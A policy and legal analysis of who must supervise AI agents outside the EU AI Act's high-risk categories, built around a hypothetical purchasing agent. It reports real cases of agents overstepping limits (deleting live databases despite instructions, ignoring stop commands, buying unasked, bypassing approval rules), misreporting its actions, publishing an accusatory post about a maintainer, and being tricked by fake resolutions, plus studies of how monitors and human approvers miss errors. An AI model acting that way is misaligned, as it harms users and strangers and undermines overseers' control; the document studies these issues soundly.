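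The fullest analysis of English law is a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce concludes that existing law can generally deal with harm caused by AI. Where no contract settles the matter, liability usually depends on negligence. The taskforce thinks it highly likely that a developer or deployer, or both, would be liable for harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much depends on how closely people supervised the system, or should have. Developers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable for uses they could not foresee.

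The statement is not binding. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the taskforce's purpose is to promote the use of English law, which gives it some reason to find that law adequate. The statement's point about foreseeability is still persuasive. An agent that can delete files may well delete the wrong ones, so a business that grants this permission could hardly call that unforeseeable.

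In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule comes from AB 316, which took effect in January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that someone else was partly at fault.

The law probably changes little in practice. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which this defence had succeeded, and cited only *Moffatt* as an attempt to use it. Business groups opposed the bill because they feared it would exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved. An amendment in September 2025 clarified which defences remained. Plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case, and the law doesn't require anyone to supervise an agent.

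### The cancelled order and the deleted files

Under these principles, the wholesaler cancelled the 40,000-euro order, even though none of its employees knew about the cancellation. If the contract did not allow cancellation, the supplier can claim damages. It would normally recover its lost profit and wasted costs rather than the full price, since it can sell the goods to someone else. If the contract allowed cancellation, the supplier has no claim, and the wholesaler has lost goods it wanted. The wholesaler can ask the supplier to reinstate the order, but the supplier can refuse if prices have risen. Some national laws let a business undo a declaration made by mistake, but a court might regard the agent's choice as a bad decision rather than a slip.

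The wholesaler could try to recover its own loss from the software firm. Success would depend mainly on what the firm promised and how far their contract limits liability. Business software contracts often exclude lost profits. The Product Liability Directive would not help the wholesaler or a supplier that is a company. Even a sole trader could not use it to recover the loss on the order, because that loss is purely financial. The model company has no contract with the wholesaler and would be hard to sue for one mistaken cancellation.

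For the deleted files, the supplier's best claim is also against the wholesaler. The supplier gave the wholesaler access to a shared folder for a limited purpose, and the wholesaler passed that access to software that could delete the files. The supplier could claim for breach of contract if their contract covers use of the folder, or for negligence if it does not. The damages might be small if the supplier had a backup, and might not cover its full loss if it should have kept one but didn't.

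The supplier could also sue the software firm for negligence, such as selling an agent that deletes files permanently without asking. The supplier would have to show that the firm owed it a duty of care, and national laws differ on when businesses owe such duties to strangers. Product liability would not cover the files even if the supplier were a sole trader, because the files are professional data. If an agent made for consumers had deleted someone's family photographs, the owner could have claimed under the directive.

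None of these laws would have required anyone to watch the agent that night. The GDPR might have required tighter access rights and a way to restore any personal data. The supplier could have insisted on a contract requiring a named employee to approve cancellations, but only if it knew about the agent and had enough bargaining power. Negligence law would have given the wholesaler a reason to supervise the agent, because a court might later find that a careful business would not have left it unattended. To decide that, the court would need evidence of how often such agents make serious mistakes and how closely other businesses watch them.

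## How non-high-risk agents behave and how closely people watch them

Most of the public evidence on agents in ordinary use comes from one model company's usage records, press reports of failures and a few experiments. It shows fairly well how closely people watch agents that write code. It is much less useful for estimating how often agents make serious mistakes, because the press doesn't cover successful runs and businesses have little reason to publicise their failures.

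### What people use agents for

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, which lets other companies' software use its models. A tool call is one request to use a tool, such as a single edit to a file. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. According to Cosmic, a software vendor, the other shares in the study included 9.1 percent for back-office automation, 4.4 percent for marketing, 4.3 percent for sales, 4.0 percent for finance and accounting, and 3.5 percent for data analysis.

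Together with software, these fields make up about 75 percent of the calls, and most of that work probably lies outside Annex III. The exact share can't be calculated, because the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose and Anthropic recorded only the field of work. Some finance agents may assess people's creditworthiness, and some back-office agents may screen job applicants. But coding agents, which account for roughly half of the activity, are not normally high-risk.

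The sample counts actions rather than agents, so a coding agent that repeatedly edits the same files appears far more often than a purchasing agent that places ten orders a day. The figures also cover only Anthropic's models, in late 2025 and early 2026.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has newer data on one product, the coding agent Claude Code, from about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Over those months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14 to 21 percent, and the share spent writing documents and analysing data roughly doubled to about 20 percent. Claude Code is increasingly doing office work and running live systems, where a mistake can affect customers immediately.

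In a typical session, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. The agent took about ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The study left out sessions that run without a person taking part, which are the ones most like the purchasing agent's night shift. Anthropic describes such sessions as a substantial share of activity.

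### How much people approve in advance

In the February study, 73 percent of tool calls appeared to involve a human in some way, and 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Only 0.8 percent of the actions, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible.

Anthropic treats its estimate of human involvement as an upper limit because Claude classified the calls and sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The estimate could also be too low, since customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Human involvement fell from 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on complex ones.

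At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. According to its records, people with fewer than 50 sessions let all actions be approved automatically about 20 percent of the time, and this rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does from when it starts until it next stops.

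Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by monitoring it and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible for a programmer at a screen. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the longest one in a thousand lasted about 45 minutes. Programmers can also test the result before anyone relies on it, which a buyer cannot do with an email that has already reached a supplier.

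By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts. Since 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Cursor, which makes a rival coding agent, offers a similar check that blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews. Only about 7 percent of conversations in that mode are interrupted.

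If the wholesaler had let software approve the agent's routine actions, it could point out in a negligence case that two leading suppliers of coding agents offer the same arrangement, one of them by default. But Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and a court might think large orders deserve the same care.

### What agent makers disclose

Businesses can rarely learn from an agent's maker how often it goes wrong. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, covering 45 items of information for each. Eight of those items concerned safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries.

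The makers of 25 of the agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card (a published safety report) on the agent itself. For the others, a customer could at best read a report on the underlying model, which would not cover what happens after a software firm connects the model to an order book.

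The index also covers the controls that a supervisor would need. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four agents that act autonomously had none. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from use. Twelve agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the customer reached a usage limit. On six business platforms, an event such as a new email could start an agent, which then finished the job without human involvement. A wholesaler that wanted to supervise its agent properly could therefore find that the product provides few tools for doing so.

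Missing information does not prove that a company skipped its tests. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence and did not test the agents, and companies gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. The index also excludes specialised products, so the purchasing agent would not have qualified.

### Incidents in ordinary use

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases. In 242 of them, the AI system was working largely by itself. The collection shows what people were able to do about the failures, but not how often agents fail, because it contains only reported failures. Wang and colleagues conclude that a person's ability to see, stop or undo an agent's actions depends on how the agent is set up as well as on the model.

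One small case closely resembles that of the purchasing agent. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator only to find cheap eggs nearby, but it bought a dozen for about $31 on the journalist's card without being told to buy anything.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database after the company's founder had repeatedly told it not to change anything. According to *Boiling the Frog* (2026) by Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, the deletion affected records on more than 1,200 executives and companies, and the agent then misreported some of what it had done. The founder was an attentive user but learned of the deletion only after it was complete. The ban on changes was only an instruction to the model, and the agent's permissions still allowed it to delete the data.

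The December 2025 case of Amazon's coding agent Kiro is more disputed. The Financial Times reported that Kiro had deleted and rebuilt a live environment at Amazon's cloud division, interrupting a service for 13 hours. Wang and colleagues add that the agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes. Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. It said the event had affected a single service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions.

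The two accounts differ less than they seem, since people set an agent's permissions, and those permissions limit the damage it can do. Amazon's explanation therefore supports tighter access and puts the responsibility on the user. In this case, the user and the agent's maker belonged to the same company. If the wholesaler's agent had done something similar, the software firm could have blamed the wholesaler's settings, and the wholesaler could have blamed the firm's product.

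In February 2026, an agent that ran on OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, offered a change to an open-source project. A volunteer who maintained the project rejected the change because an AI system had generated it. The agent then searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe the agent as acting independently and don't name anyone who was running it. The volunteer had never used the agent. Much like the wholesaler's supplier, he had no control over it and no obvious person to call.

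Two other cases from 2026 show that watching an agent can achieve little if the controls are poor. A security researcher at Meta had told an OpenClaw agent to wait for approval, but it began deleting her inbox and kept going despite repeated commands to stop. In April, a Cursor agent running on Claude deleted the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS, as Mallett (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. The deletion took about nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to read a log, understand the problem and intervene. Only narrower permissions, a delay or a required approval would have helped.

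The most recent large case happened inside the EU. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a Swedish television show a few weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the agent as unsupervised, and TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* reports that the premiere was delayed. Annex III does not list television editing, so if the reports are accurate, the Act would not require anyone to watch such an agent even after its high-risk duties take effect.

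When Anthropic repeated its vending-machine trial, it had a second AI agent supervise the shopkeeping agent as its chief executive. While the two agents ran the machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000 in three weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* describes how journalists talked the shopkeeper into setting every price to zero, then presented a fake board resolution that both agents accepted.

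The people closest to the machine were its customers, who had more to gain from fooling it than from correcting it. But according to the Journal's own account, carried by To Vima, Anthropic had designed the trial to expose weaknesses. The losses were part of the test, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would fare among suppliers who want to keep a customer.

Agents can also go wrong when users make serious requests. Bisconti and colleagues tested nine models in a simulated office, where a user first asked for harmless changes to files and later for a dangerous one. Overall, the agents made the dangerous change in 44.4 percent of cases, with rates ranging from 20.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Both are small, cheap models, so the best current ones may do better. But because the rates vary so much, a business could face more risk if its software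 firm switched to a cheaper model without telling it.

### Whether people catch agents' errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. The studies used an agent that operates a web browser. It shows its plan, lists its steps, takes screenshots and asks for approval before irreversible actions, so participants had far more information than most office software would give them.

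In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct figure.

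In the second study, participants used one of three kinds of summary to judge answers that the agent had already produced. They recognised 39 percent of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when it was a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. The participants' explanations show that many accepted a wrong answer because the steps leading to it looked reasonable.

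For the third study, the researchers built an improved display based on the checklist. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Each study had only twelve people, so the percentages are imprecise, but the results still suggest that a better display may not solve the problem of oversight.

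A much larger experiment tested how well people judge single steps they are asked to approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers thought they were in a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

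Anthropic ran this experiment while preparing to make the automatic check its default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and an engineer with a real database might read more carefully. Low stakes are a less likely explanation for the decline over a session, because the stakes were equally low at the start. The decline also fits how people behave with their own work. Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of its plans, but only 3 percent of its requests to carry out a single action. They seem to pay attention when they have a real choice to make, but stop reading when they face dozens of routine requests.

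The automatic check can also fail. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version, reports that the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. This is a serious limitation for purchasing, because cancelling an order is an everyday action, and whether it is a mistake depends on what the wholesaler wants. A program that is good at spotting destructive commands might not flag it.

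People may be better at this kind of judgement. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of agents that ran laboratory experiments. The person detected 12 percent of the worker agents' errors in each of two experiments and 26 percent in a third, and the agents found many of the others themselves. But the person and the agents tended to find different errors. The agents often traced faults through code and logs, while the person could check whether the results made physical sense. A buyer at the wholesaler could make a similar check, since the buyer knows that the warehouse is nearly out of boxes.

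### Approving the purchasing agent's actions

Suppose the purchasing agent takes 400 actions a day and a buyer needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking every action would take the buyer 3 hours and 20 minutes, more than 40 percent of an eight-hour day, and the agent would have to stop whenever the buyer went home.

Suppose also that one action in 1,000 is wrong and that errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in a day is then 1 − 0.999<sup>400</sup>, or about 33 percent, and a five-day week would average two errors. The error rate is only an illustration, and real errors are unlikely to be independent. An agent that misreads one delivery calendar may cancel a dozen orders as a result, so the same number of errors would be concentrated in fewer days.

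How much full approval would help depends on how closely the buyer pays attention. If the buyer caught 13.6 percent of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance that at least one got through in a day would fall from 33 to 29 percent, a small improvement for more than three hours' work. A buyer who caught 90 percent would reduce it to about 4 percent, but nobody in these studies came close to that over hundreds of prompts.

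The wholesaler could instead review only the actions it cannot undo. At the 0.8 percent rate in Anthropic's sample, that would be about three actions a day. The number would probably be higher, because Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible and a purchasing agent writes to suppliers all day. The table also shows the result if one action in ten is irreversible.

| What the buyer checks | Actions a day | Time needed | Share of errors the buyer could see |
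|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | None | None |
| Irreversible actions, at 0.8 percent | About 3 | About 1.5 minutes | 0.8 percent |
| Irreversible actions, at 10 percent | 40 | 20 minutes | 10 percent |
| Every action | 400 | 3 hours 20 minutes | All |

The last column is calculated as if errors were equally common in every kind of action. If they are, even the more cautious version of selective review misses 90 percent of them. The wholesaler could reverse those errors, but only if someone noticed them in time. A wrong stock figure is easy to correct at first but becomes expensive once the agent has ordered goods based on it. Selective review therefore works best with a second check, such as a daily comparison of orders with actual stock.

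Its advantage is that the buyer sees 40 requests instead of 400, and each one matters. The requests to cancel the 40,000-euro order and delete the supplier's files would both have been among them, and would have waited until morning for someone who knew the order was valid. The buyer might still have approved them out of habit, but would have had the chance to refuse.

The software must hold the action until the buyer answers. The researcher at Meta had told her agent to wait for approval, and the Replit user had told the agent to change nothing, but in both cases the model could ignore the instruction. A reliable approval step has to be built into the software that runs the tools, where the model cannot skip it. The software firm has to provide that step, and the wholesaler has to assign someone to respond to it.

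## Whether a responsible overseer is missing

A wholesaler can ask its software firm for a reliable approval step, but neither company has to set one up. The wholesaler would still probably have to pay if its agent wrongly cancelled an order. Separating the duty to watch an agent from the duty to answer for what it does helps show whether a responsible overseer is missing.

### Overseer, accountable party and liable party

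People use "responsible" for at least three roles:

- The *overseer* watches the agent while it runs and can intervene.
- The *accountable party* answers to a public authority for how it built or used the agent, and may face orders or fines.
- The *liable party* pays compensation to those whom the agent harms.

At a swimming pool, the lifeguard watches the swimmers, the company that runs the pool answers to the safety inspector, and the builder may have to pay if a faulty drain injures someone. One company can have all three roles, but filling one does not fill the others, so a pool with good insurance and a yearly inspection can still have no lifeguard.

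A *responsible overseer* has both a legal duty to supervise an agent while it runs and the power to intervene. Many parties have only the power. On the night of the cancelled order, the wholesaler could have withdrawn the agent's access rights. The software firm could have switched the agent off if the firm hosted it, and the model company could have blocked the agent's requests. None of them had a legal duty to be watching. A careful wholesaler might supervise its agent anyway, but it could stop at any time without breaking any rule on oversight.

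### The argument in four premises

The case that a responsible overseer is missing rests on four premises:

1. Some agents that can do serious damage are not high-risk under the Act.
2. The Act does not require the provider or deployer of such an agent to arrange human oversight.
3. The Act's loss-of-control duties bind the model provider, which is often another company, and cover only systemic risk.
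4. No other law requires anyone to supervise the agent while it runs.

If all four are true, nobody is legally required to oversee such an agent. The parties can still create a duty by contract, for example by agreeing that a named employee will approve every cancellation.

The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems cast doubt on the first premise. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads paragraph 12 as effectively creating a presumption that a broadly marketed, multi-purpose system has high-risk purposes. If the final version keeps that paragraph, many general office assistants will become high-risk and the Act's oversight duties will apply to them, which would greatly reduce the number of agents without an overseer.

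The paragraph would not affect an agent sold for one unlisted purpose, such as buying supplies or writing code. The maker of a general assistant could still avoid it by consistently excluding the listed uses. In the same draft, the European Commission describes the high-risk category as "limited and proportionate", covering only systems that pose a significant risk to health and safety or adversely affect fundamental rights. A lost order or a deleted company database normally does neither. The Digital Omnibus kept this approach. Under the amended Article 6, a system used solely for purposes such as service efficiency, automation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

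It is hard to estimate how many agents fall outside the high-risk categories. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative, in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI. The study predates the final Act, so the share may be lower now. But the premise holds as long as some damaging agents are outside, and coding agents are enough to establish that. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and backups in about nine seconds.

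### What authorities and model companies can do

The second premise may seem to leave out the national authorities, which can act against AI systems that present a risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, EU product law lets them demand documents, enter business premises and carry out unannounced inspections. A company that expects an inspection has a reason to keep its agent under control.

An authority is still not an overseer, because it does not watch the agent and usually learns of a problem after the damage is done. Under Article 79, it can order corrections only if it finds a breach of the Act, and leaving an ordinary agent unattended is not a breach.

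The authorities' powers therefore fill part of the accountable role. The software firm answers for its transparency notice, and both companies answer for staff training and prohibited practices, but neither has to explain why nobody was overseeing the agent. The supplier can complain to the authority but cannot sue under the Act itself, which, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, gives citizens no private right of action.

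A more practical objection to the third premise is that the safer a model is, the less it matters whether anyone supervises the agents built on it. If a model company trains its model to ask before deleting anything, that safeguard covers every agent built on the model, including those whose users never check them. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that some risks are best handled this way. For example, a model company can prevent its model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than dozens of agent providers can with overlapping safeguards. Better models might also prevent more damage than a tired employee who approves hundreds of requests a day.

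But model companies cannot fully anticipate what will happen once their model is part of a particular agent with its own tools and permissions. They also don't know which orders the wholesaler needs, and they have no duty to find out.

It is even less clear who should deal with harm that arises between agents. Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, and each keeps accepting the other's small changes until the order is ten times too large, although no single message was harmful. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that the Code of Practice recognises risks from interactions between agents but gives no guidance on whether model providers bear any responsibility for them.

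### Whether other laws require supervision

The law firm Steptoe says AI agents are subject to "a layered and overlapping set of existing legal instruments" rather than a dedicated framework. Among existing laws, data protection and negligence law come closest to requiring supervision.

The GDPR is a serious candidate for a law that already requires oversight, because its duties are continuous and an authority can enforce them before anyone suffers harm. In some cases those duties might require a person to check what the agent does with personal data, but the wholesaler could usually comply by limiting the agent's access and keeping backups instead.

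Negligence law provides the better objection. If a careful business would supervise an agent that can delete other people's files, leaving it unattended breaches the duty of care. In that sense the wholesaler already has a duty to supervise, though it isn't written in any statute. A few court rulings to that effect could change business practice more than a voluntary code would.

However, the wholesaler owes this duty only to certain people, who can normally enforce it only after they have suffered a loss. The wholesaler might also meet the duty without supervising the agent, by blocking it from deleting files. Until courts decide some cases, no business can know how much supervision is enough. A lawyer could advise the wholesaler to watch its agent, but could not cite a rule on who must do it or when.

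The fourth premise also has exceptions in regulated industries. EU rules on algorithmic trading require investment firms to monitor their algorithms in real time while the algorithms send orders to the market. The premise is therefore true only of laws that apply to businesses in general, and only of a specific duty of supervision. With those limits, the argument holds for ordinary purchasing, coding and office agents. The trading rules also show that EU lawmakers can write such a duty when they think mistakes could be costly enough.

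### Four arrangements

Who fills each role depends on who supplies the agent and who uses it. The table assumes that the agent is not high-risk and that no contract or industry rule requires supervision.

| Arrangement | Overseer | Accountable party | Liable party |
|---|---|---|---|
| A business uses a model company's own agent | Empty | Partly filled, by both companies | Filled, usually by the business first |
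| A business uses a third party's agent | Empty | Partly filled, by three companies | Filled, usually by the business first |
| A private person uses a commercial agent | Empty | Partly filled, by the companies but not the user | Filled, by the user or a company, depending on the harm |
| A private person runs downloaded weights | Empty | Almost empty | Filled in law, by the user, but often hard to enforce |

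When a business uses a model company's own agent, the model company comes closest to being an overseer. It can notice a suspicious series of cancellations and stop the agent, but it is required, at most, to look for signs of systemic risk.

When a business uses a third party's agent, as the wholesaler does, there is also no responsible overseer, and the knowledge needed to oversee the agent is more scattered. The three companies also answer to different authorities, none of which would have grounds under the Act to ask the wholesaler why it had left the agent unsupervised all night.

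A private person who uses a commercial agent has none of a deployer's duties. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the Act's rules do not affect private use. The GDPR has a similar exemption for personal and household activities. The agent's provider still has its own duties, such as transparency.

There are good reasons not to make people supervise their own shopping, since a household whose agent orders too many eggs will notice the mistake and bear most of the cost. But a private agent can also write to strangers, publish posts or change shared files, and the exemption for personal use still applies when it harms somebody else. The European Commission's *Recital 13*, which explains this exemption, acknowledges that an AI system may affect people other than the deployer.

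The user normally has to resolve an unwanted purchase with the seller, while the agent's maker may have to pay compensation if a defect destroys private data. Someone is therefore usually liable, although the user may find it expensive to prove a claim over a small loss.

When a private person runs an agent on downloaded weights, there may be no company involved in operating it. The developer of the weights is responsible, at most, for the decision to release them. Only the user can switch the agent off, and the user has no duty to monitor it.

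The Act is slightly unclear about whether a hobbyist who connects a downloaded model to an email account is a provider. An individual who puts a system into service for their own use can be a provider, and Article 2(10), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts private individuals only from the obligations of deployers. Read literally, the Act might therefore treat the hobbyist as a provider. The Bundesnetzagentur's answer suggests that regulators do not read it this way. Even if they did, the hobbyist would have no oversight duty unless the agent was high-risk.

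Negligence law applies to hobbyists too, so in principle they are liable for harm they carelessly cause, but this is of little use to a victim who cannot identify them. When an OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer in a blog post, the volunteer had no obvious person to complain to, and whoever was running the agent may not have known about the post.

### Many hands, the responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

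Three older ideas about responsibility for technology are often applied to agents. They describe different problems, and some fit the case of a missing overseer better than others.

The *problem of many hands* arises when so many people contribute to a result that none has a full view of it or full responsibility for it. Gardhouse and colleagues apply it to agents, citing the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 work on accountability in computing. They argue that the Act divides duties between companies on the assumption that each can manage its risks with information from the others, but that this information may be too vague or arrive too late.

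In the purchasing agent example, the model company knows how the model behaves in tests, the software firm knows what the tools can do, the wholesaler knows which orders it needs, and the supplier knows which files are irreplaceable, but nobody knows all of this. More companies may be involved, since other businesses often make the tools that agents use. Gardhouse and colleagues call this perhaps the "thorniest" version of the problem, because a toolmaker may be neither a model provider nor an AI system provider under the Act.

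The service that hosts the supplier's shared folder, for example, could have kept deleted files for thirty days, but it has no role under the Act. If the agent were high-risk, the software firm would need a written agreement with its component suppliers specifying the information and technical access they must provide. The Digital Omnibus amended that rule but did not extend it to other agents.

Lawmakers tied the duty of oversight to high-risk status, so a company that built the model, made the agent and used it in its own office would still not have to supervise the agent's purchases. The same is true of a hobbyist who runs the whole agent alone. The problem of many hands explains why each company might reasonably expect another to notice a mistake, but it cannot fully explain why nobody has to oversee the agent.

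The *responsibility gap* concerns who can be blamed for what a machine does. Traditionally, people blame its manufacturer or operator. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn undermine this practice, because their makers and operators cannot in principle predict how they will behave and so cannot be held morally responsible or liable. Society would have to either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the reasoning by saying that the less people can control a technology or intervene in it, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

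This argument fits the wholesaler's case poorly. Anyone could have foreseen that an agent with permission to cancel orders might cancel the wrong one, even though nobody could have predicted which order or when. The wholesaler chose to give it that permission and could have taken it away. Courts and lawmakers have also mostly rejected the legal side of the argument by attributing a program's actions to the business that uses it. A manufacturer can also remain liable for a product that develops unexpected harmful behaviour.

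Matthias's argument is more convincing when the behaviour is strange even for an AI agent, or when an employee had no say in how the company set the agent up. Philosophers have since distinguished gaps in blame from gaps in *active responsibility*, the obligation to prevent harm. The missing overseer is closer to a gap in active responsibility, because the supplier knows whom to blame for its deleted files but nobody had the job of protecting them.

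The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described almost the reverse of Matthias's problem. In what she called a *moral crumple zone*, a person takes the blame for a failure of an automated system over which they had little control, and this protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which much of the public blame fell on the operators and pilots.

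Nobody was in that position on the night of the cancelled order, because nobody had been told to supervise the agent. The wholesaler could soon put somebody in it by filling the role badly. For example, it might make a junior buyer approve 400 actions a day, without time to check them or authority to change the agent's permissions. The buyer would miss mistakes, as nearly everyone in the experiments on approval did, and would then be blamed for them. The agent would be hardly any safer, even though the wholesaler had formally appointed an overseer.

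A business can be in a similar position to Elish's operators. Gardhouse and colleagues warn, based on American experience with software, that suppliers may shift risk management to users who lack practical control. A small wholesaler that has to pay for a fault in a model it cannot inspect has some reason to feel unfairly treated. But it still has much more control than those operators did, because it decides whether to use the agent and what the agent can access.

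The problem of many hands therefore best describes how the wholesaler's agent came to run without anyone watching it. The moral crumple zone is mainly a warning about how not to appoint an overseer. The responsibility gap is the least useful of the three concepts here, because liability law already identifies someone to pay.

### Whether low-risk agents need an overseer

The lack of a responsible overseer is a problem only if there should be one. One can reasonably argue that most agents outside the high-risk categories should carry no oversight duty. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) points out that Recital 26 of the Act calls for "a proportionate and effective set of binding rules", and criticises the Act's separate category for general-purpose models as inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. On this view, lawmakers should regulate a use because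 it is dangerous, not because the technology is new or powerful.

The practical arguments for this view are strong. Checking every action of the purchasing agent would take a buyer more than three hours a day and might catch few mistakes. Most actions are easy to reverse. The wholesaler loses money when its agent orders badly, so it already has a reason to find the right amount of supervision, and it can judge this better than a lawmaker can. For decades, businesses have let software reorder stock and pay invoices without a general law requiring anyone to supervise it.

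These arguments are convincing for an agent that books meeting rooms or drafts reports. They are weaker when the agent can do irreversible damage to other people, who did not choose it and save nothing from its use. The supplier had no say in whether the wholesaler supervised the agent that deleted the supplier's files. Compensation may not restore those files, and the wholesaler might have taken more care if it had expected to bear the full loss.

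The term "low-risk" can also be misleading. An agent falls outside the Act's high-risk categories because of its purpose, however much it can delete or spend. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that an agent's risks can grow as it gains new tools and permissions, while its legal obligations stay the same. Proportionality, which spares the room-booking agent needless duties, therefore also supports some duty for an agent with broad access to other people's property, though it does not support constant human attention for either.

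In September 2026, a European Commission spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Soares reports that the spokesperson was answering a question about a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the development of frontier AI so that safety research could catch up. The Commission's further explanation to Soares concerned the duties of companies that provide advanced models, including their duty to assess loss of control. These remarks do not necessarily reject the idea that a responsible overseer is missing for agents outside the high-risk categories.

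Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, similarly told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers to deal with dangerous models but needs more resources, technical expertise and political backing. That may be right about models, but neither Benifei nor the Commission was discussing whether a wholesaler must oversee an agent that buys its packaging.

The European Commission has been more cautious about agents in general. Its view that the Act covers them does not settle whether anyone has to supervise them. The Commission also says that the AI Office is monitoring developments and, "if need be", will consider strategies to address the risks that agents may pose.

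## Proposals to extend oversight duties to more agents

The Commission could change a small part of the Act by itself if it decided that ordinary agents needed closer oversight, but any change that covered the purchasing agent would need new legislation. Researchers and advisers have suggested classifying agents by what they can do without supervision, or confining them to narrow settings. A third approach is to expect some basic precautions from every organisation that runs an agent. Singapore has set out this approach in detail as voluntary guidance.

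### What the Commission can change by itself

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III through a delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself and Parliament or the Council can block. In the 2024 text, a new use must fall within one of the eight areas the annex already lists and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already there. When the Commission compares the risks, it must consider, among other criteria, how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome.

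Autonomy can therefore strengthen the case for adding a use to the list, but the use must still meet both conditions. The Commission could perhaps add agents that administer a power company's computers, because critical infrastructure is a listed area. It could not add agents that purchase supplies, because purchasing belongs to none of the eight listed areas. Purchasing would also fail the other condition, because a cancelled order causes only financial loss.

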